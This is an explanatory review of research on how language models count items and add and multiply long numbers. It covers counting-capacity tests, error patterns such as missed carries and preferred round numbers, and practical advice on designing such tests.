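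Dividing the task into parts can delay the drop in accuracy. On the symbol task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's halfway point rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of this benefit because it made mistakes when joining correct parts.

All five models in that study are large, and none of the tasks was counting aloud, where each step is much easier. In the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues, which required a lookup and an addition every turn, even Qwen3-32B fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The smaller Qwen3-8B kept the ledger counter correct for 400 steps because it only had to add one each time.

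### How to run a count-to-100 test

A suitable prompt is "Write every whole number from 1 to 100 in order, separated by commas. Do not leave out any numbers and do not write anything else." A base model should get "1, 2, 3," to continue instead. An output limit of 1,000 tokens is enough for a direct answer, since the list takes only about 390 tokens even if every digit, comma and space is a separate token. A reasoning model needs a higher limit to fit its working.

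The tester should first sort the replies, so that a refusal or an abbreviation doesn't count as a miscount:

| Reply | Record |
|---|---|
| No count, or an offer to do something else | refusal |
| Dots or "and so on" in place of numbers | abbreviation, with the last number before it |
| The model ends the reply before 100 | early stop, with the last number |
| The reply reaches the output limit before 100 | cut off; repeat with a higher limit |
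| A number that doesn't follow from the one before | miscount |
| The count continues past 100 | failure to stop |

A reply can belong in more than one row, for example if the model skips 47 and later abbreviates. If the model abbreviates, it helps to rerun the test with the numbers 1 to 20 already written at the start of the reply. If it then continues correctly to 100, it can count that far, and the abbreviation came from how it responded to the prompt.

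Each number should be checked against the one before it. Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as the share of correct updates, regardless of whether the previous value was right, and task accuracy as the share of runs without any error. If a model counts from 1 to 100 and skips only 47, it makes one mistake in 98 steps. Scoring by position in the list would mark 53 of its 99 numbers wrong.

The record of the first error should include the numbers just before and after it, which show whether the model skipped a number, repeated one or jumped back, and whether a carry was due. The first error may cause later ones, so it is best to calculate the error rate only from the steps up to and including the first error, as Serval does.

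A count from 1 to 100 has 89 steps that change only the last digit and 10 that carry. If a model failed at one carry in 50, a single count would contain a carry error only about 18% of the time. Short runs that start just before a carry, with prompts such as "37, 38," or "197, 198,", test carries more efficiently. If the outputs are sampled, 20 full counts without an error contain 1,980 correct steps, which suggests an error rate below about 0.15% per step if the errors are independent.

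A tester can check for a sharp rise in errors beyond some length by asking for counts to 50, 100, 200 and 400 and comparing the error rate over the first 50 numbers of each. If that rate rises with the length requested, the requested length affects the model from the start. If the first 50 numbers are equally reliable in all four counts and errors become more frequent only later, the cause may be the growing text or the larger numbers. Starting a short count at 350 helps distinguish these two causes, because the numbers are large but the text is short.

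## Counting items that are already in the text

Counting items that are already in the text is harder than counting aloud, because the running total goes up by one with each item but isn't written down anywhere. If the reply has to be a single integer, the model must also work out the final total before it writes anything.

One of the two tasks can be much harder than the other for the same model. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B kept a running number correct through 400 records in Serval's ledger test. When asked how many a's a row contains, the same model is reliable only up to about 25, according to Dai and Fan's counting-capacity test, which they published in May 2026 and have since revised.

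### How the counting-capacity test works

The model has a standing instruction to count exactly and return only one integer. It then receives the question 'How many occurrences of "a" are in this sequence?', followed by a comma-separated row of a's. Because the items are identical, the task doesn't depend on knowledge or word meaning.

The scan starts with a single "a" and adds one more with each request, so it tests every length once. Dai and Fan switch off tools, request greedy decoding and allow up to 8,192 tokens per reply. A program reads the last integer in the reply and marks it right only if it equals the number of items. A reply without an integer counts as wrong.

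The position of the first error would be a poor measure of capacity. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model was right again at some greater length, so the first error was usually an isolated slip. It also tends to come earlier when a tester tries more lengths. Dai and Fan instead fit two accuracy rates to the whole series of right and wrong answers, one up to a boundary and one beyond it. The first rate must be above one half and the second below it. For a boundary after the kth of n lengths, they calculate

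$$\ell(k) = k\,g(\hat p_1) + (n-k)\,g(\hat p_2), \qquad g(p) = p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Here p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the shares of right answers before and after the boundary, and 0 ln 0 counts as 0. The result, called the log-likelihood, measures how well the two rates fit the series. The capacity is the boundary with the highest log-likelihood.

Dai and Fan declare a boundary only if the two-rate fit improves on a single constant rate by more than ln n. They stop the scan once they have found a boundary and accuracy beyond it is significantly below one half.

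For example, suppose a model is right at every length from 1 to 20, but only at 24 between 21 and 28. The best boundary comes after 20, where accuracy drops from 100% to one in eight. The two-rate fit scores 12.7 higher than the constant-rate fit, well above the required ln 28 ≈ 3.3. The scan stops at 28, and the capacity is 20 even though the model also got 24 right.

Under the one-half rule, a minor loss of reliability does not count as the limit. A drop in accuracy from 100% to 95% would be statistically detectable over several hundred lengths, but the model would still count correctly almost every time.

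Exact marking also makes the test hard to pass by guessing. A model that picked at random from four values around the true count would get more than half of 21 lengths right only about 0.6% of the time.

The first version of the test was more lenient, so its results aren't comparable with those of the latest version. It gave the model 16 sequences of roughly the same length, accepted an average error of up to 5%, and started the search at about 32 items. Dai and Fan's supplement to that version of *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models* lists a capacity of 2,176 for Claude Opus 4 and 0 for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the latest version, Claude Opus 4 has a capacity of 580 without reasoning and 627 with it, Qwen3 8B has 25 without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B has 21. The zeros apparently meant that a model failed at about 32 items, not that it couldn't count at all.

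### How far models can count

Dai and Fan tested 205 models, some of them both with and without reasoning. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. The median rose only slightly, from 44 for models released in 2025 to 56 for those released in 2026. The median context window, the amount of text a model can take in, grew from 230,400 to 1,000,000 tokens between the same two groups, so models can accept much longer lists than they can count.

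The catalogue includes 15 instruction-tuned models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. For models with a reasoning setting, the table gives the result with reasoning off. The interval shows which other boundaries would fit the answers almost as well.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Counting capacity | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 | 12 | 12–15 |
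| Gemma 3n E4B | 7.9 | 17 | 16–22 |
| Ministral 3B | 3.8 | 19 | 19–19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.3 | 20 | 20–27 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12.2 | 20 | 20–29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 21 | 20–24 |
| Ministral 8B | 8.9 | 21 | 21–31 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 | 21 | 21–25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 24 | 8–25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 | 25 | 24–26 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14.8 | at least 27 | 26–30 |
| Ministral 14B | 13.9 | 31 | 30–35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2 | 32 | 15–39 |
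| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.7 | 35 | 35–36 |

Qwen3 14B's capacity is known only as a lower bound because its replies ran out of tokens before wrong answers could establish an upper limit. Its provider also left reasoning enabled when asked to turn it off. The other 14 models have a median capacity of 21.

Small differences in the table mean little, because two scans of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%. Scores are only loosely related to model size in this range. Llama 3.2 3B scored higher than Mistral Nemo, which is almost four times as large. Changing the letter or the separator can also shift the result considerably.

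### How abruptly counting fails

A two-rate fit would place a boundary in the middle of even a gradual decline, so it can't establish that a collapse is sudden. Dai and Fan measured the decline separately by scanning ten large models five times each around their boundaries. In the nine models with a measurable decline, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% over a median of 26 lengths, or about a tenth of the model's capacity.

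For a model with a capacity of 100, the fall in accuracy would take about 10 items, while a constant error rate per item would spread the same fall over 200. Even the most gradual of the nine declines, which spanned 43% of capacity, was steeper than the accuracy curves that Hou, Zhou and colleagues found for long repetitive tasks.

The smallest capacity among these ten models is about 90, so it is less certain how sharp the collapse is in small models. Some intervals in the table suggest that the sharpness varies. Only one boundary fits well for Ministral 3B, while anywhere from 15 to 39 is plausible for Gemma 3 12B, which suggests that its right and wrong answers alternated over much of that range.

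### What the wrong answers look like

Beyond the boundary, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reasons before it answers, was often wrong by exactly 100. In one scan, 32 of its 47 errors there were 100 too low. It usually got the last digit right, and when asked for only the last digit, it was correct in 233 of 240 tests with up to 479 items. It apparently counted correctly within each hundred but miscounted the number of hundreds.

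To check whether the error arose in writing the digits, Dai and Fan asked for the answer in words. The model then wrote "one hundred ninety-seven" when the correct answer was 297, and half of its errors were again exactly 100 too low. This rules out writing the final number as the cause, but the error could still have occurred in the reasoning text. Errors of ten also occur without reasoning, where Gemma 4 26B's most common wrong answer was ten below the true count.

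Other wrong answers are round numbers far from the truth. In the first version of the study, 500 was the most frequent wrong answer after a collapse. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items, then answered 60 for a range of longer sequences and 100 for still longer ones. Such an answer is little help in estimating a sequence's length, because the model gives the same number for many lengths.

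The third pattern is small errors. Dai and Fan read 697 incorrect reasoning texts and found two causes that match the patterns in the answers. In 95 texts, the model counted in groups and got the size of the last group wrong, so its total was off by a few. In 125, it counted its own copy of the sequence and stopped at a round total.

About 9% of all replies were something other than a single integer, mostly beyond the boundary. Some models returned nothing or wrote out a count, and a few copied the sequence back.

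### Copying the items instead of counting them

Dai and Fan also removed the arithmetic from the task. They gave two models the same rows of a's and required them to copy each row exactly into a tool that records text. A program then compared the number of items in the copy with the number in the prompt.

Both models could copy items without error well past their counting capacity. Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a capacity of 352, made exact copies of up to 420 items. Its longer copies left out whole blocks and were 50 to 200 items short. Claude Sonnet 5, with a capacity of 89, made exact copies of up to 448 items. Beyond that, its copies had up to 475 extra items.

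The results suggest that adding up is only part of the difficulty, because a model can also lose its place in a row of identical items when it only has to copy them. The control doesn't show whether the error comes from reading the row, tracking position or deciding when to stop. Claude Sonnet 5 can copy much longer rows than it can count, so being able to copy a list doesn't imply being able to count it.

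Such copying seems to be hard because the items are identical. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) compares how speech-synthesis models read out repeated items and equally long lists of different items. With six or more different items, 94.3% of the recordings contained exactly the right number of items. With repeated items, the share was 40.5% for six items and 6.8% for 32. Different items let a model check which one comes next, and this explanation would also apply to text models.

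Different items don't make counting easier in the same way, because a model can't tell from an item how many came before it. In another test by Dai and Fan, six open models counted one kind of item scattered among others. They were right only 10 to 48% of the time, although they could count much higher when all the items were identical. This task also requires the model to decide which items to include.

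Malek and colleagues found a similar difficulty in ordinary paragraphs. With five tries per problem, Gemma 3 27B could almost always count how often a word appeared in a short paragraph, but it solved only 10% of the problems that involved counting a single character. Characters usually occur more often than words, and the model also receives them grouped into tokens, so this comparison can't show how much each factor contributes to the difficulty.

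### Counting capacity and long tasks

Dai and Fan argue that counting capacity reflects an ability that long tasks also require. They compared it with time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, using figures published by the AI evaluation organization METR. Across 24 models, the rank correlation was 0.83, or 0.74 after controlling for general capability. They found the relation by screening 66 benchmarks, and it remained significant after they corrected for the screening. They caution that 24 models are few and that adding counting capacity may not improve predictions of the time horizon. Claude Opus is a clear exception to the relation. Over four releases, its time horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while its counting capacity stayed near 600. None of the 24 models is known to be small, so a low counting capacity is weak evidence that a small model will fail at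 long tasks.

### Lists of words and the numbers models prefer

Ait Hou and colleagues used bracketed lists of 3 to 15 items with spaces between them, which are closer to what a user might want counted than a row of identical letters. They gave nine models the same 1,300 prompts in September 2026. For each length, there were 20 lists of each of five kinds: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, and random strings.

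The table shows the share of lists of common words that six of these models counted correctly. Only Qwen 2.5 14B counts as small.

| Model | 10 items | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | Most common wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 12, 13, 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 12, 14, 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 13, 14, 15 |
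| Gemma 2 27B | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10, 11, 12 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11, 8, 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11, 10, 12 |

Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted all 20 lists of ten words, only one of the 20 lists of eleven, and 15 of the 20 lists of twelve. The result at twelve shows that the model hadn't lost track of the length after ten, although a test that stopped at eleven would have suggested a limit of ten. The model tended to answer 12 for eleven items and 14 for fifteen. Across all five kinds of list, its accuracy was 40 percentage points higher at lengths 10, 12 and 14 than at 11, 13 and 15.

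The correct answers at even lengths may therefore overstate how well Qwen counts. A model that could estimate the length only to within one and always gave an even answer would score 100% on even lengths and 0% on odd ones.

Ait Hou and colleagues also describe Gemma 2 27B as favoring even numbers, but a preference for the number 10 better explains its scores on lists of common words. Nearly all of its advantage at even lengths comes from lists of ten, where it scored 0.75, compared with 0.15 on lists of nine and 0.10 on lists of twelve. Its most common wrong answer was also 10.

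The other two small models made different errors. Gemma 2 9B gave the same answer to many of the longer lists, and its most common wrong answer was 11. A model that answered 11 to every list of 10 to 15 items would score 33 points lower on even lengths than on odd ones, which is close to Gemma's measured gap of 30 points. Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers were always too low, and its scores imply that it got no list of 10 to 15 common words right.

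That last result seems to contradict the capacity of 21 that Dai and Fan measured for the same model. The two tests use different wording and items, but the separator between items may matter too. Dai and Fan used commas, and when they switched to spaces, the capacity of the related Llama 3.3 70B fell from 28 to 11.

### Is there a single cause?

Two common explanations attribute counting errors to the input: tokenisation splits the items into confusing pieces, or the model's attention spreads too thinly as the list gets longer. Ait Hou and colleagues argue that, under either explanation, different models should fail in similar ways, with accuracy falling as the input becomes harder.

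A steady loss of attention can't explain why Qwen 2.5 32B did far better at twelve items than at eleven. All seven models in the main comparison counted random strings more accurately than common words, although the strings take up about four times as many tokens. The models' errors were distinctive enough that a classifier could tell which of the seven had produced a set of 40 wrong answers 93% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B still did better with even numbers of items when the question was reworded.

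This is good evidence that no single fault in the input produces all the wrong answers. It is weaker evidence against a shared limit on counting, because several models could lose the exact count for the same reason, such as representing length imprecisely, and still write different numbers. Such a limit would fit the collapse across model families in Dai and Fan's tests. Ait Hou and colleagues place at least part of the fault late in the process, since a linear probe can usually still read the true count from the activations when the answer is wrong.

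The patterns also vary within a model family. Gemma 2 9B and 27B are biased toward different numbers, and Qwen 2.5 72B tends to answer too high, while Qwen 2.5 14B more often answers too low. With only 20 lists for each length and kind of item, differences between single scores in the table are uncertain unless they are large.

### Running a counting test on a small model

Testing every list length from 1 to 60 identical items covers the range in which small models fail and takes only 60 short requests. Repeating the test with two other letters shows how much the result depends on the item. The tester should record the full reply and the signed error (the answer minus the true count). These records show patterns that an accuracy percentage hides, such as errors that stay at −10 or answers that stay at 50 while the list grows.

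The test should include every length in the range. Because models favor round or even numbers, a model tested only on 10, 20 and 30 items may get credit for answers it would have given anyway. The enumeration study by Hou, Zorzi and Testolin has this weakness, since its targets were all multiples of ten. A simple check is to compare accuracy at 19, 20 and 21 items. If a model answers 20 for all three, it has estimated the length instead of counting the items.

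Testing a model on 20 different word lists of each length gives a usable first estimate of its accuracy. If it gets 10 of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 30 to 70%. Lists of 3 to 15 items are long enough to find errors in most of the models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested, but a model that counts them all correctly needs to be tested on longer lists.

Numbering the items in the prompt, as in "1. a, 2. a, 3. a", provides a control because the model can read the total from the last label instead of counting. If the model fails this version too, it may have misunderstood the question or the required format, so its score on the unnumbered list is poor evidence about counting. If it passes the numbered version with 40 items but fails the unnumbered one with 25, it can follow the instruction and write the answer but has trouble counting the items.

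## Adding and multiplying long numbers

Long addition requires only adding single digits and carrying at most 1 per column. It is hard for a language model because the model writes the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on carries from the columns to its right.

To add 52,714 and 37,288 on paper, one starts with the units, which sum to 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1. The tens, hundreds and thousands digits each sum to 9, and the carry makes each sum 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1 all three times. The leading column is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, and the total is 90,002.

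A model that answers directly has to write the 9 first. The next three columns to the right each sum to 9, so each produces a carry only if it receives one. The leading digit therefore depends on the units digits. If the second number were 37,285, the total would be 89,999.

Long runs of columns whose digits sum to 9 are rare in random numbers. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs sum to 9, so the column to the right is enough to determine the carry 90% of the time. But a sum of two 30-digit numbers contains about three columns that add up to 9, and a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

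### Shifted numbers and missed carries

Bie and colleagues tested how well six language models add numbers of increasing length. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers and asked each model, "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. The accuracy of all six fell far below 100% as the numbers got longer. The decline was uneven, and GPT-5 did better at every third length. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code was much more accurate.

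The researchers then sorted the wrong answers with two rules that a program can apply. A wrong answer counts as a misalignment error if its first six digits match those of a sum produced by shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. A model that shifts the first number one place to the left adds 5,555,550 + 123,456 and gets 5,679,006, so any wrong answer that begins with 567900 counts. An answer that just repeats one of the two original numbers does not count as a misalignment.

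The program finds close-carry errors by checking the first wrong digit from the left. It counts the error if that digit is 1 too large and the column to its right totals 9, or if the digit is 1 too small and that column totals 10. These totals include any incoming carry. For 10 + 19 = 29, an answer in the thirties is a close-carry error, and so is an answer in the twenties for 11 + 19 = 30. The sum 199 + 199 = 398 has no close carries, because its middle column totals 19.

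Random errors are unlikely to fit either rule. A random answer would match one of the shifted sums about 0.002% of the time. If the first wrong digit were random, it would fit the close-carry rule about 2% of the time, because about a fifth of columns are close carries and only one of the nine possible wrong digits fits.

| Model | Errors that fit either rule | Most common shift in misaligned answers |
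|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | varies in direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. A missed carry usually changes a few digits of the answer, but misaligning the numbers changes almost all of them.

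Gemma 3 27B is the closest of these models in size to a small model, and the rules explain little more than half of its errors. Some of the rest were runaway answers, which Bie and colleagues define as answers at least 50% longer than the true sum. No one seems to have published the same test on models below 15 billion parameters, so the mix of errors in small models is unknown.

### Are carrying errors independent?

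Bie and colleagues apply the compound-error formula to close carries alone. If a model gets each one wrong with probability p and every other column right, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An 80-digit sum has about 16 close carries, so a 2% error rate at each would leave 0.98¹⁶, or 72%, of the sums correct. At 30 digits, 89% would be correct.

Their test on problems with 15 close carries left out answers with any other kind of error. They chose p for each language model so that the formula gave the observed error rate. The formula therefore has to match overall accuracy, so the test is whether it predicts where the first error falls. If errors are independent, the chance of passing exactly i close carries before the first error is p(1 − p)^i.

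Gemma 3 27B fits this distribution well. Several other models depart from it at the last close carry, where they made fewer errors than predicted. This matches their generally higher accuracy on the final digits of a sum.

The test is less demanding when p is small, because the predicted distribution is almost flat. At p = 2%, the first error should fall on the first close carry in 2.0% of problems and on the fifteenth in 1.5%. A good match then mainly shows that errors are spread evenly along the number, and some problems could still be harder than others.

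### How far ahead small models look

The best evidence on why small models miss carries comes from short sums. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on three-digit numbers. They propose that a model predicts each carry from only the next column to the right. That is enough for the first digit of 147 + 293, because the tens sum to 13 and must produce a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens sum to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and a model that ignores them can only guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

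Mistral and Gemma, which write one digit per token, were tested on five sets of 100 problems. The table gives the share of answers with the right first digit.

| Case | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens sum to 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
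| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The models fail where the proposal predicts, but they do clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so they must get some information from the units. Gemma's accuracy on the first digit also suggests this. It scored 97%, and 98% when the prompt included a solved example, while a one-column lookahead would be right 95% of the time on random numbers. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 97.4% for the lookahead, which is close to what they measured, but they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally common. In random numbers, 9 is the most common sum.

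Llama-3-8B writes up to three digits in a single token. It made no errors on the two difficult sets, presumably because it has to work out all three digits at once. But its accuracy dropped when a carry had to cross from one token to the next. In 111,382 + 111,634, for example, the carry starts in the tens, passes through a hundreds column that sums to 9, and changes the last digit of the answer's first token.

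Adding more than two numbers makes the lookahead less reliable because the carries can be larger. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, so a column sum that ends in 7, 8 or 9 leaves the digit to its left uncertain. That applies to 30% of columns, compared with 10% for two numbers. Baeumel and colleagues found that the first-digit accuracy of Mistral and Gemma declined roughly as they predicted, then fell below the prediction with eight or more numbers.

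Whole answers became wrong much faster. Without a solved example in the prompt, the models got these shares of sums right:

| Model | Two numbers | Four numbers | Six numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 60% | 11% |
| Gemma-7B | 97% | 38% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 42% | 6% |

A short lookahead can't be the main reason for this drop. No carry enters the units column, so the units digit needs no lookahead. Yet Gemma's accuracy on that digit fell from 98% with two numbers to 58% with four and 21% with six. The model also has trouble adding six digits in a single pass.

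### A carry as a rounded estimate

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation that allows for a partial view of distant columns. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each with three 10-digit numbers to add. For every digit of the answer, they calculated a carry potential, which adds up the columns to the right with less weight for each further column:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

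Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding the potential Φ down gives the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model estimates this potential with some random error and then rounds it down. A small error can change the carry by 1 when the potential is near a whole number, but not when it is near 1.5. For the leading digit, the potential is 1.0002 in 52,714 + 37,288 and 0.9999 in 52,714 + 37,285, so a model would need an extremely precise estimate to tell the two apart.

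If the errors in the estimate have a standard deviation of 0.05, for instance, the model almost never gets the carry wrong when the potential is 0.5, but it does 16% of the time at 0.95 and about half the time at 0.9999.

Two results support this account. Qwen3-4B's errors occurred mostly where the potential was close to a whole number. Problems with different carries also formed separate clusters in a map of the model's last-layer activations, but among problems with the same column sum, the activations shifted gradually from one cluster toward the next as the potential rose. The account also explains why Mistral and Gemma do better than a coin toss when the tens sum to 9. The potential in those problems ranges from 0.90 to 1.08, so some are easier than others. It predicts that 256 + 142, at 0.98, is harder than 251 + 141, at 0.92. The five problem sets could be split by potential to test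 this, but Baeumel and colleagues report only the averages.

### Numbers as separate digits

Both accounts assume that a model handles a number column by column. It isn't obvious that a model such as Llama 3 does this, because its tokenizer encodes 347 as a single token.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested whether Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent a number as separate digits or as a single value. They fitted probes that read each digit from the model's activations as a position on a circle, where 9 lies next to 0. On numbers below 2,000 that they had not used for fitting, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. Probes for the value of the whole number were right at most 1% of the time. Probes for digits in most other bases scored below 20%, although base 5 reached about 70%.

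To check whether the model uses these digits, researchers shifted one digit by 5 in Llama's activations, for example to turn 375 into 325, and asked the model to add zero to the number. The model wrote the intended number in 10 to 15% of trials and came within 1 of the intended digit in about half. The digits on the circle therefore affect the output, but the model probably also stores the number in other ways.

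Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of units for the hundreds, tens and ones digits in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models. They ran two sums and copied one group's activity from the second run into the first. For example, copying the ones group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 changed the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such a swap changed only the intended digit in 51% of trials for the ones, 33% for the tens and 69% for the hundreds. The groups are large, though. The main experiments also used sums without carries, so they show little about how one column affects the next.

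This way of handling numbers makes comparing digits more informative than measuring how far an answer is from the true sum. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, and for sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit. An answer that is off by 100 may therefore come from the same kind of mistake as one that is off by 1.

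### Why multiplication is harder

In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Two 3-digit numbers need 9 of these partial products and two 10-digit numbers need 100, whereas adding two 10-digit numbers takes only 10 column sums. The carries are larger too. In 99 × 99, the tens column is 81 + 81 plus a carry of 8, or 170, so 17 is carried to the next column.

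*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) summarizes the amount of work in a multiplication as its arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits in both numbers times the number of those digits that aren't zero. For 47 × 36 the load is 4 × 4 = 16. For 347 × 468 it is 6 × 6 = 36, but for 300 × 400 it is only 6 × 2 = 12.

They fitted a curve to each model's accuracy as the load increased. The table gives the load at which the curve passes 50%, then the accuracy the same curve implies for numbers without zeros.

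| Model | Load at 50% | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 | 86% | 18% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 90% | 21% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 99% | 68% | 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 97% | 72% | 8% |

The percentages are approximate because load explains only about half of the variation in most models' results. Load ignores carries, for instance, so 11 × 11 and 99 × 99 have the same load. Even so, several models go from mostly right to mostly wrong when each number gains one digit.

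Unlike the other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100 and began to fail only at about 360, which corresponds to two 10-digit numbers with a zero in each. It also produced at least ten times as many tokens as the others, so it probably wrote out the partial products.

### How well small models multiply

None of the models in that table is small. The most detailed small-model results come from Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*. They gave five models 16,991 multiplication problems, from 1 × 1 to 3 × 4 digits, in the form "47 × 36 =". They used greedy decoding and allowed only ten tokens, which left no room to write out intermediate steps.

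| Model | Products right | Wrong tens digits that were correctly odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

The overall scores overstate how well the models multiply, because more than half of the problems have at most two digits per number. Qwen3.5-2B got 67% of these easier problems right, but only 27% of the 3 × 3-digit problems. Gemma 4 E2B's accuracy fell from 40% on 2 × 2-digit problems to 3% on 3 × 3 and under 1% on 3 × 4. The smallest model had the highest score, so size is a poor predictor of accuracy within this range.

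Carries also affected accuracy in multiplication, which was highest without carries and lowest with more than two for nearly every size of problem. But the errors didn't follow the pattern that Wen and colleagues found in addition. When Bolton and colleagues fitted the rounding account to Qwen3.5-2B's results on multiplying two-digit numbers, it described them less well than a constant error rate did.

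Qwen3.5-2B's errors had a different pattern, shown in the last column of the table. If the correct tens digit was 6, for example, the model's wrong digit tended to be even too, such as 4 or 8. A wrong digit chosen at random would match the correct one in being even or odd about 44% of the time. A carry that is off by 1 would turn an even digit into an odd one, so it can't explain most of these errors. But in the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by 1.

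Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself. The effect is strong in only one of the five models and absent in Gemma and Llama, so it isn't a general feature of how small models multiply.

### Which digits of a product are right

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by only 1.1% on average, so their leading digits were usually right. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) reported the same advantage for leading digits in earlier experiments with Llama 2 and Mistral models. For products of two 5-digit numbers, Mistral-7B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.99 and the correct last digit 0.22. Llama 2 13B gave them 0.86 and 0.13.

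The first digit of a product can depend on the whole calculation, but rounding usually gives it. For example, 592 × 392 = 232,064 starts with 2, and so does the rounded product, 600 × 400 = 240,000. The last digit requires only the last digits of the two numbers, 2 × 2 = 4.

The low score for the last digit has more than one cause. When Gambardella and colleagues supplied all the earlier digits, the probability of the correct last digit rose to 0.55 for Mistral and 0.43 for Llama 2 13B. These averages come from only ten problems for each combination of lengths. The earlier digits aren't needed to calculate the last one, but they show the model where the number ends. For 592 × 392, both Llama models most often ended the answer before writing a sixth digit, so they may have got the length of the product wrong rather than the multiplication of 2 by 2.

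Training can improve a model's accuracy on the first and last digits of a product more easily than on the middle ones. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) describes training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 64,800 products of 3- to 5-digit numbers. Accuracy exceeded 95% for the first and last digits but fell to about 10% in the middle. Rounding the factors can often give the first digit, and multiplying their last digits gives the last, but the middle digits depend on the most partial products as well as carries.

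### Why published scores disagree

The marking method can completely change a test's result. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to multiply numbers step by step. They report that smaller models collapsed at 4-digit numbers, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were always right up to 8 digits, and all seven failed at 15 digits. The perfect scores seem to contradict the steep decline that Balter and colleagues measured for GPT-4o.

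Patil and colleagues accepted any answer within 0.5% of the true product. The product of two 8-digit numbers has 15 or 16 digits, and an answer usually passes if roughly its first three digits are right. Their results therefore show how well models estimate products when they can write out their working, but don't establish that the models can multiply exactly.

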